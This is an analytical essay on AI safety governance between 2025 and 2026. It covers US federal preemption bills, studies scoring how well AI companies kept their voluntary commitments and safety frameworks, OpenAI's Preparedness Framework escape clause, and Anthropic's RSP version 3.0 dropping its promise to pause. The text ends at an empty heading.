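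Safety groups still opposed the bill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The objection is strongest if AI changes quickly, because a three-year ban would have stopped states from responding to new dangers while Congress decided what to do. States had passed every American law on frontier safety that existed at the time.

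### Where preemption stood in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would prohibit states from placing new duties on developers for independent auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets.

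To prevent developers from writing weak frameworks, the bill would also have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements, which developers would have to meet along with their own promises. Large developers would undergo annual audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to assess continually whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside the company.

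The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by the November elections. Those elections changed its prospects by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bill's ban on state duties with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. If federal law required one audit a year, for instance, a state could require two. Trahan also wants the revised bill to give evaluators permanent access to the largest laboratories and let the government pause models when developers fail to reduce catastrophic risks adequately.

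Trahan argues that SB 53 has disproved the claim that state rules would make America lose its lead, since California is still home to many of the top AI companies. But the law had been in force for only eleven months and mostly required what those companies were already doing, so its record is weak evidence about the effect of a law that could stop a release.

No federal statute overrode the state frontier laws at the start of December 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast still described it as a proposal at the end of November. New federal duties were also far from certain. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both chambers, though Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, according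 to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Even floor preemption, which lets states exceed a federal minimum, would leave courts with the difficult question of which law is more protective. New York requires faster incident reports than California but does not protect whistleblowers, so a federal law with moderate requirements on both would be more protective than either state's law in one respect and less in the other.

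## How well companies kept their pledges in 2025

By the end of 2024, sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined public evidence that each company had done what it promised. On average, companies had such evidence for 53% of the promised actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The evidence runs only to 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, so the scores describe the companies' record before the retreat.

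### Public evidence for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 actions, using the original wording, and gave a company one point for each action its own publications showed it had taken. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three actions, including running a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and action. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to empower trust and safety teams.

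The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic described a programme for insider threats. (The body of the study gives an average of 22.9%, but only the abstract's 17% fits the study's company scores.) Some of the zeros matter less because several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

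Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because those with no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

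These scores measure what the companies disclosed, not what they did. Apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of their actions. A company with excellent security could score zero for it by publishing nothing, and it might have good reason to do so, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. A score could also make a company's conduct look better than it was. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. An average of 53% therefore means that outsiders could not confirm from the companies' own publications that they had taken nearly half of the promised actions, some of which they may still have taken.

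Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done about it and whether they would have done the same without the commitment. Nobody asked the signatories for such a report in 2023.

### What the safety frameworks promise

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them, while six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework's commitments from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%.

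Eight companies appear in both studies. The table adds xAI, which did not sign the White House commitments.

| Company | White House commitments: promised actions with public evidence, end of 2024 | Safety framework: score on risk-management criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
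| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The lower numbers on the right do not show a decline, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had kept a short list of commitments, while Stelling and colleagues compared the company's framework with what a nuclear operator or an airline might have to write down.

The frameworks were strongest on procedure. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But none scored above 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven did not mention internal audits of AI risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference from the company.

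Companies could score much higher by adopting practices that already exist. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For instance, G42 promised annual outside audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations, neither of which requires a scientific breakthrough. Developers could still reasonably object that the standard is unfair, because airlines learned from decades of accidents and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

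The study has other limits. It gives credit for having a capability threshold even if the company has set it too high to be useful, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises on paper. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

Companies' rankings depend on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but they note that two other ratings put Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, also placed Google DeepMind above Meta. Both ratings include safety research and published test results, on which Google DeepMind does well. Its framework scores lower because it contains many phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

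### OpenAI's escape clause

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework with a version that has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and before release it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new route, and needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

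OpenAI also announced an escape clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the full framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

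Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 20. Terrorists can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent less harm than before. Under the clause, OpenAI could block only 50 and still be more protective than the rival. Any other developer with a similar clause could also weaken its safeguards until they were only a little stronger than those of the most careless developer.

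OpenAI has a point that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased. If five developers each consider only the small risk they add, all five can loosen their safeguards, and the total increase in risk may be large. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this reasoning because it would start a race to the bottom. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay ahead of the other developer's slows such a race but does not prevent it.

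Even when OpenAI does not invoke the escape clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already created by other developers' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to announce publicly when it invokes the clause, but not when this factor influences an ordinary decision.

The new framework narrowed other promises. In 2023 OpenAI had said that qualified third parties would audit its scores. It now promised to work with outside evaluators if it decided a release warranted deeper testing and if such testing was "available and feasible". It also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the original four categories of risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and required solutions across society. It said it would rely instead on its rules against political manipulation and its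 investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal of persuasion and of the escape clause.

Other changes made the framework stronger. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement, previously part of the model autonomy category, its own category, although it moved the rest of model autonomy, such as self-replication, to a list of subjects for further research. The framework also explicitly covered some powerful systems that the company used only internally. OpenAI promised Safeguards Reports on how well its protections worked, in addition to its reports on capabilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version "clearly better" than the old, especially for covering misaligned models inside the company, but "totally inadequate" overall, partly because the safeguards section said little about how confident OpenAI had to be that its protections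 worked.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher verdict in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified the framework's clauses by whether each one demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action by OpenAI's decision-makers. They found that the framework requests tests for a few risks but demands no tests. It prioritizes risks in only three of the 24 categories in a standard list compiled by researchers at MIT. They also concluded that it encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones.

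OpenAI could object that its text says High-capability models "must" have safeguards. Coggins and colleagues do not count this as a demand, because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and cannot force a chief executive to do anything. By that standard, nothing in a voluntary policy could count as a demand, so the finding results more from the method than from OpenAI's wording. The method would presumably give the same result for Anthropic's policy.

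The claim about "medium" capabilities is also weak. OpenAI deleted the word from its framework, and Coggins and colleagues infer from this that the company encourages the release of models with such capabilities. But the 2023 version already allowed OpenAI to release medium-risk models, so the deletion did not loosen anything.

The paper's stronger finding is that the chief executive has the final say on releases, as in the 2023 version, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot block them. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore be following the framework. This matters more now that California requires developers to follow their frameworks, because a court cannot punish a company for using a power that its framework gives it.

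OpenAI's best answer is that its board can reverse any such decision. Coggins and colleagues reply that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helps to lead the board's safety committee. They cite an announcement from May 2024, but Altman left the committee when OpenAI reorganised it that September. The board is therefore more independent of him than they suggest, although directors must still be willing to overrule him.

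### Anthropic deletes the Biden-era pledges

In early March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its web page of voluntary promises without announcing the change. The deleted text included pledges to share information about AI risks with industry and government and to study bias and discrimination. Anthropic left in place a separate Biden-era pledge on sexual abuse images, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*.

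The timing raised suspicion because Trump had revoked Biden's order six weeks earlier and Anthropic wanted government contracts. The Midas Project pointed out that the commitments had no expiry date and did not depend on which party held the White House. Several companies had also confirmed after the November election that their commitments still stood.

In a statement to TechCrunch, reproduced in All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, Anthropic then said that it remained committed to the promises and would add a section showing how its work matched them, "to prevent further confusion". Its co-founder Jack Clark also said that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By late August the White House commitments were back on Anthropic's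 list.

There is no evidence that Anthropic stopped testing models, sharing information or studying bias during those months. The deletion suggests that the company may have seen less advantage in displaying its promises to Biden once Trump was president, although Anthropic never gave that as its reason. The episode also shows that a watchdog reading a website could get a promise restored without help from a regulator. The Midas Project could do this because the deletion was visible. It would have had more trouble noticing if Anthropic had kept the page and quietly cut back the work.

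### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental" on 25 March 2025. Members of the public used the model for about three weeks before Google published its first model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In 2023 Google had promised to publish a report on every significant new model. Whether the model card was late depends on whether that promise covers experimental releases. If it doesn't, a company can delay its duty to report by labelling a model experimental.

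Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported in September that civil society groups still worried about Google DeepMind's "novel way to release new models". Even a three-week delay matters, because outsiders need the test results most when a model is new, and a model card published after release cannot help anyone argue that the company should have waited.

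xAI's case was more serious. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing the results of its evaluations, according to Stelling and colleagues. It published a card the following month. Its draft safety framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework came out in August without them.

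xAI could say that it had never adopted the draft, so it broke no policy then in force. Companies publish drafts partly in order to revise them, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. Even so, a threshold is useful only if a company keeps it when a model reaches it. If xAI thought its original numbers were wrong, it could have published better ones. By leaving them out, it made it harder for anyone to say whether its next model required stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 5% for its commitments on reducing risk, the lowest score of the twelve companies.

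### Promises kept and added

Companies also kept some demanding promises in 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it had promised in 2023 for models that could substantially help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out, so it strengthened security around the model's weights and added systems to block help with such weapons. No law required these measures, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI four months earlier.

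In a later revision of the same policy, Anthropic had also changed a 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 level before first training an ASL-3 model. Its online summary of changes did not mention this explicitly, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. When Opus 4 came out, a critic accused the company of abandoning the promise. Anthropic thus kept the more important promise, to apply the safeguards, but loosened one meant to ensure that it wrote the next set of rules in time.

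Most large developers also met their promise to publish a framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order and around the time of the Paris summit. By then, the governments they had made the promise to were already losing interest in it. In April, Anthropic filed a report under a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7 and that the OECD runs. But Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers its opening question on risk by referring readers to the company's website.

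Government testing continued too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still giving the British and American institutes access to models in September, after both institutes had received new mandates. Hersey interprets this cooperation as part of an attempt to prevent strict rules. If so, the companies still thought such rules were possible. But they had other reasons to cooperate. The institutes offered free expertise on weapons and hacking, and good relations with governments help a company win contracts.

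Chinese developers also made new promises. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged to assess their models' safety before release and keep testing them afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that an updated version in July 2025 added risks from misuse in "frontier fields" and attracted five new signatories. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed a voluntary framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. China's government was adding AI rules at the time, so these pledges fit the theory that companies promise more when they expect regulation. But a state-backed industry alliance organised the first pledge, and Chinese companies may have had little freedom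 to refuse.

### How much did the retreat change?

None of the scores can be used to measure whether companies kept their pledges better or worse after the retreat from regulation began. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before then, and Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks mostly written or revised afterward. The two studies used different criteria, so the difference between their results is meaningless. SaferAI had rated companies in 2024, but that rating covered all their public documents, and the later one covers only their frameworks.

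A better test would apply the same criteria to the same companies at the end of 2024 and again a year later. It would score conduct as well as documents, for example by recording how many days passed between each model's release and its safety report. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed, which would allow such comparisons of companies' frameworks. The test would also need a precise date for each change, because Trump's revocation in January 2025 could hardly have caused a company to abandon a promise by November 2024, although his election might have influenced the decision.

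Competition intensified at the same time as the regulatory retreat, so even a clear decline between the two dates would not show that the retreat caused it. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price, on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked Biden's order. Any company that weakened its promises in the following months could have been responding to either event or both.

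Some of the pressure on safety commitments predated the retreat from regulation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's new framework followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so that period includes nearly two years before the retreat. Companies also missed promises in 2024, while governments were still planning laws. For example, there were delays in giving Britain's AI safety institute access to models.

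Researchers could better separate the effects of competition and the lack of a law by comparing promises within a company. In a hypothetical example, a company's score for keeping promises on a subject covered by law falls from 60 points to 55, while its score for similar promises that no law covers falls from 60 to 45. Competition affects the whole company, so it might explain a fall of 5 points in both scores. The lack of a law could then explain the other 10. This method works only if competition would otherwise have affected both sets of promises equally. It would mislead if legislators had chosen to cover only the promises that were easiest to keep, as CSIS's comparison of the state laws suggests they sometimes did.

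OpenAI and Anthropic treat manipulation differently in their voluntary policies and their legal compliance frameworks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025. Three months later, the EU's code of practice named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published later to explain how the company meets the European code and California's law, covers harmful manipulation. In July 2026, Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments listed harmful manipulation among the subjects of its legal compliance framework, but not among the risks for which its voluntary policy sets thresholds.

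Both companies faced the same rivals whichever document they were writing, so competition alone does not explain the difference. American state laws do not cover manipulation, which suggests that the European code explains it. This is the best evidence from the period that law affects what developers promise. However, it comes from only two companies and concerns what they wrote, not how carefully they tested. "Persuasion" in OpenAI's old framework may also have covered different conduct from "harmful manipulation" in the code.

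Competition and regulatory retreat are also hard to separate because each can intensify the other. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments. If one developer shortens its tests by a month because an expected law has been abandoned, its rivals may shorten theirs to keep up. A study that attributed the rivals' decisions entirely to competition would leave out the effect of the change in government policy.

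## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which left out the promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it lacked the required safeguards. The company first made that promise in September 2023 and retained it through several revisions. Its announcement gave three reasons for the change: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and a single company would struggle to provide the safeguards planned for more capable models. The second reason makes this the most direct evidence that the retreat from regulation weakened a safety promise, though Anthropic's account of its own motives needs checking against the dates and the wording of its policy.

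### What changed and what did not

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would take the measures it thought necessary for safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides these measures into plans the company will carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

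| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| AI Safety Levels | A ladder of safeguards for future models, with the upper levels largely undefined | A label for safeguards already in place |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
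| AI research threshold | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's job, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Safety argument at that threshold | An "affirmative case" that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Standards to meet before going further | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
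| Risk assessment | Reports on whether models had reached thresholds and whether safeguards were adequate | Risk Reports every three to six months on the overall level of risk |
| External review | Some outside expert input | Public review of some Risk Reports |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. The company promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, including the software that blocks dangerous requests and the security around its model weights. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints and the rule that its board must approve changes. It did weaken its commitments about what it would do later, when its models became more dangerous.

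Anthropic still promised to delay in two narrow situations. In the first, it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

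Suppose four developers, including Anthropic, are about to reach this level within weeks of one another. Two of Anthropic's rivals can show that they have contained the risk, but the third cannot. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and a single careless rival is enough to release it from the other promise. Anthropic could also continue if it knew too little about its competitors, since it has to delay only when it has strong evidence about them. This reverses the default under the old policy, which was that the company would stop unless it could justify going on.

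Anthropic may also now justify continuing partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, an argument its 2023 policy ruled out. If it does so when the risk across the industry is high, its Risk Report must describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and the steps it took to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows similar comparisons but requires less explanation.

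Risk Reports cover some models that the public cannot use, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must state whether the benefits justify the risks and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. It could therefore publish a report calling the danger high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause the same public reaction as a pause.

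Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and may publish whatever they like except confidential information. But Anthropic has to use them only when the report both covers a model above a high capability threshold and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions.

The Roadmap is more specific than the standards it replaced, but weaker. The old policy never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards it referred to, while the Roadmap sets dated goals, such as building an automated method that finds more ways around the company's safeguards than hundreds of outside bug bounty participants can. Anthropic grades its own progress, and missing a goal does not delay any model.

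### Thresholds that nobody could read

The first of four premises behind the new policy is that capability thresholds proved ambiguous. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

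Anthropic had similar trouble assessing its models' ability to do AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower research threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

An obvious objection is that Anthropic could respond to uncertainty at later thresholds with caution, as it did in May 2025 when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that precaution has drawbacks. The ASL-3 safeguards cost the company a reasonable amount, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. A false alarm at the next level might have stopped the company for years.

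The expense also gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund accept that the old policy created this incentive, and Karnofsky thought it was already distorting the company's risk assessments. This is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own model triggers a pause, but a weaker one against the pause itself, since an independent evaluator could make that judgment.

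### A climate against regulation

Anthropic's second premise was that governments had prioritized competitiveness and growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". The original policy depended on governments to help with the most demanding safeguards, so the lack of that help undermined it.

Critics could point to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic's announcement lists as successes of its policy. Karnofsky answered that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He is right about the American laws. The EU code does impose a duty to stop, but a rival could comply with it while accepting more risk than Anthropic's standard allows.

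Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic cannot pause because its rivals would not, it should most want a law that binds all of them, and they judge that its lobbying fell short of what this reasoning required. Other critics argued that a leading developer helps to create the political climate and so cannot treat it as beyond its control. Anthropic did set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that become stricter as risks increase, and said it would use its industry recommendations in its policy work. Karnofsky feared that asking for too much would damage the company's credibility. That fear may be justified, but a company that gives up a promise because no law exists takes on a stronger duty to campaign for one.

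### Safeguards beyond one company

The third premise is that no company can meet the highest security standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, grades security for model weights by which attackers it could defeat. The fifth level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic's announcement quotes RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

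This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because the security standard Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is mostly SL4, one level lower, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible in the passage Anthropic quoted. Karnofsky argued more broadly that the company had no plausible way to protect its weights from state-backed attackers in time without pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

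But a pause commitment is meant for the case where safeguards aren't ready. If they will take years, the company can still keep its promise to stop until then, though doing so will be expensive. The difficulty of building the safeguards therefore cannot justify dropping the promise unless pausing would itself be harmful.

### Whether pausing alone would help

The last premise in Anthropic's policy is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem in which the careful company's pause also makes the outcome more dangerous.

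Whether that is true depends on how much Anthropic's work at the frontier adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and how much the safety research it can do only there reduces the risk its rivals create. Suppose the work adds 2 percentage points. If the research removes 3 points, pausing would raise the total risk by 1 point, but if it removes only 1, pausing would lower the total by 1 point. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Anthropic has a strong financial interest in believing that its research matters more.

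The calculation also leaves out how others would respond. Williams and Freund think a pause would credibly signal danger and might prompt governments to act. Karnofsky argued that, in the climate of early 2026, a company that stopped alone would instead look alarmist, and competitors close behind would use the opportunity to raise money and recruit its staff. He also thought a company in the lead could propose a general slowdown more credibly than one that had dropped out. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in some future circumstances, but he doubted that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a promise.

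Some critics rejected the distinction between careful and careless developers, arguing that a careful company stops being careful if it moves as fast as a careless one to keep up. Anthropic can reply that it still has better safeguards at the same speed, but that defense holds only as long as its safeguards remain better. The new policy commits Anthropic to maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections, but its goals for stronger ones are not binding.

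Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic could pause as promised, keep the promise but invoke an escape clause when the time came, or openly drop the promise and publish more about the company's risks. They were initially rather negative about the third option but came to prefer it, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it will not follow. They also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused.

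Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to publish the Roadmap and the Risk Reports in February and leave the promise in place until a model forced it to decide whether to pause. Version 3.0 says that the situation it describes, in which a responsible developer would fall behind by pausing, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky conceded that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but objected that staff had to know whether to work toward achievable goals or toward safeguards they thought out of reach. Waiting would have kept some pressure on the company for longer, but its staff would have put effort into work they considered misdirected.

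### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Many people had taken the promise as unconditional. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and had invited outsiders to hold it to account. Others said people had chosen their careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of this, that his own writing had always mentioned escape clauses, and that he had never expected voluntary pauses to be the main benefit. But he agreed that the original policy had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and said Anthropic was responsible for that.

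The text of the old policy supports both sides. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, of October 2024, widened this exception in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. From that point the promise depended on what competitors did, but the company still publicly described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

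People who had read the footnote had less reason to feel deceived in 2026, but few people base their plans on a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. The damage to trust also affects the new policy. Its Roadmap works only if missing a public goal embarrasses Anthropic, and the company may find a missed goal easier to explain away now that it has done the same with an earlier promise.

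### How much the political climate explains

Karnofsky first pushed for the revision in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's executive order and in the same month as the Paris summit. This timing is consistent with the theory that the retreat from regulation caused the change. But he said that the poor prospects for strong regulation were no longer news by 2026, and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Karnofsky, who led the work, gave the political climate less weight than Anthropic's official announcement did.

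The footnote of October 2024 shows that Anthropic was worried about competitors before most of the retreat from regulation, which is harder to explain by Trump alone. Anthropic made its promise depend on rivals three weeks before the presidential election, when Biden's order was in force and the EU had just adopted its AI Act. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a few weeks earlier, but a company usually drafts such a policy over months.

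Anthropic's argument depends on both competition and the lack of regulation, because rivals could take advantage of a pause only if no law made them pause too. Biden's reporting order would not have required a pause, so its repeal probably mattered little in itself. The larger loss was the expectation that stronger regulation would follow. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that governments would help by the time it reached the most demanding thresholds. By 2026 it was close to those thresholds, but government help was still a long way off.

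Measurement problems do less to explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They account for its decision to replace fixed lists of safeguards with general arguments about risk, and a law would not have solved them. But a company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold could set a lower one or let someone else decide, and still keep its promise to pause.

The changes also fit the theory of regulatory threat reasonably well. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise, kept the easier ones and published more about its risks. If only competition and costs had driven the changes, disclosure should have shrunk too. However, Williams and Freund note that California's law and the EU code already require developers to provide much of the information in Risk Reports in some form. Some of the new disclosure was therefore less voluntary than it seemed.

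Comparing two of Anthropic's own documents gives firmer evidence. Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, along with its references to cyber operations, and gave no explanation. The compliance framework that Anthropic had published two months earlier to satisfy SB 53 covered all three. Anthropic faced the same rivals when it published both documents. The evidence on cyber operations is weaker because the previous voluntary policy had listed them only as a subject under assessment.

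The evidence suggests that Anthropic acted when it did because it was approaching thresholds with expensive requirements, and that the lack of any law likely to bind its rivals strongly influenced what it chose. If the company had expected such a law, it could have treated a pause as a temporary setback, though it might still have rewritten its thresholds.

### Whether other companies followed

Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026, so a change to Anthropic's could spread. Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use the revision as an excuse to drop their own promises to hold back models, without copying the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped that rivals would instead imitate the new policy and feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports.

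No one has established that any company weakened its framework in 2026 because Anthropic had done so. The best-documented weakening by a rival is the escape clause OpenAI added in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 and six months after Anthropic's footnote. OpenAI may have been imitating that footnote, or the two companies may have responded separately to the same competition. To show that version 3.0 influenced other companies, one would need a later case in which a company removed a promise to hold back a model and cited its rivals' actions as the reason.

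Even without imitation, the two policies now interact, because each depends on what competitors do. Anthropic will match careful competitors, and both policies help to keep the leading developers careful if all of them can show that they have contained the risk. If one cannot, Anthropic has no obligation to delay and OpenAI may relax its safeguards. The outcome depends heavily on whether developers can verify one another's safeguards, which neither policy can ensure.

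### Four revisions in five months

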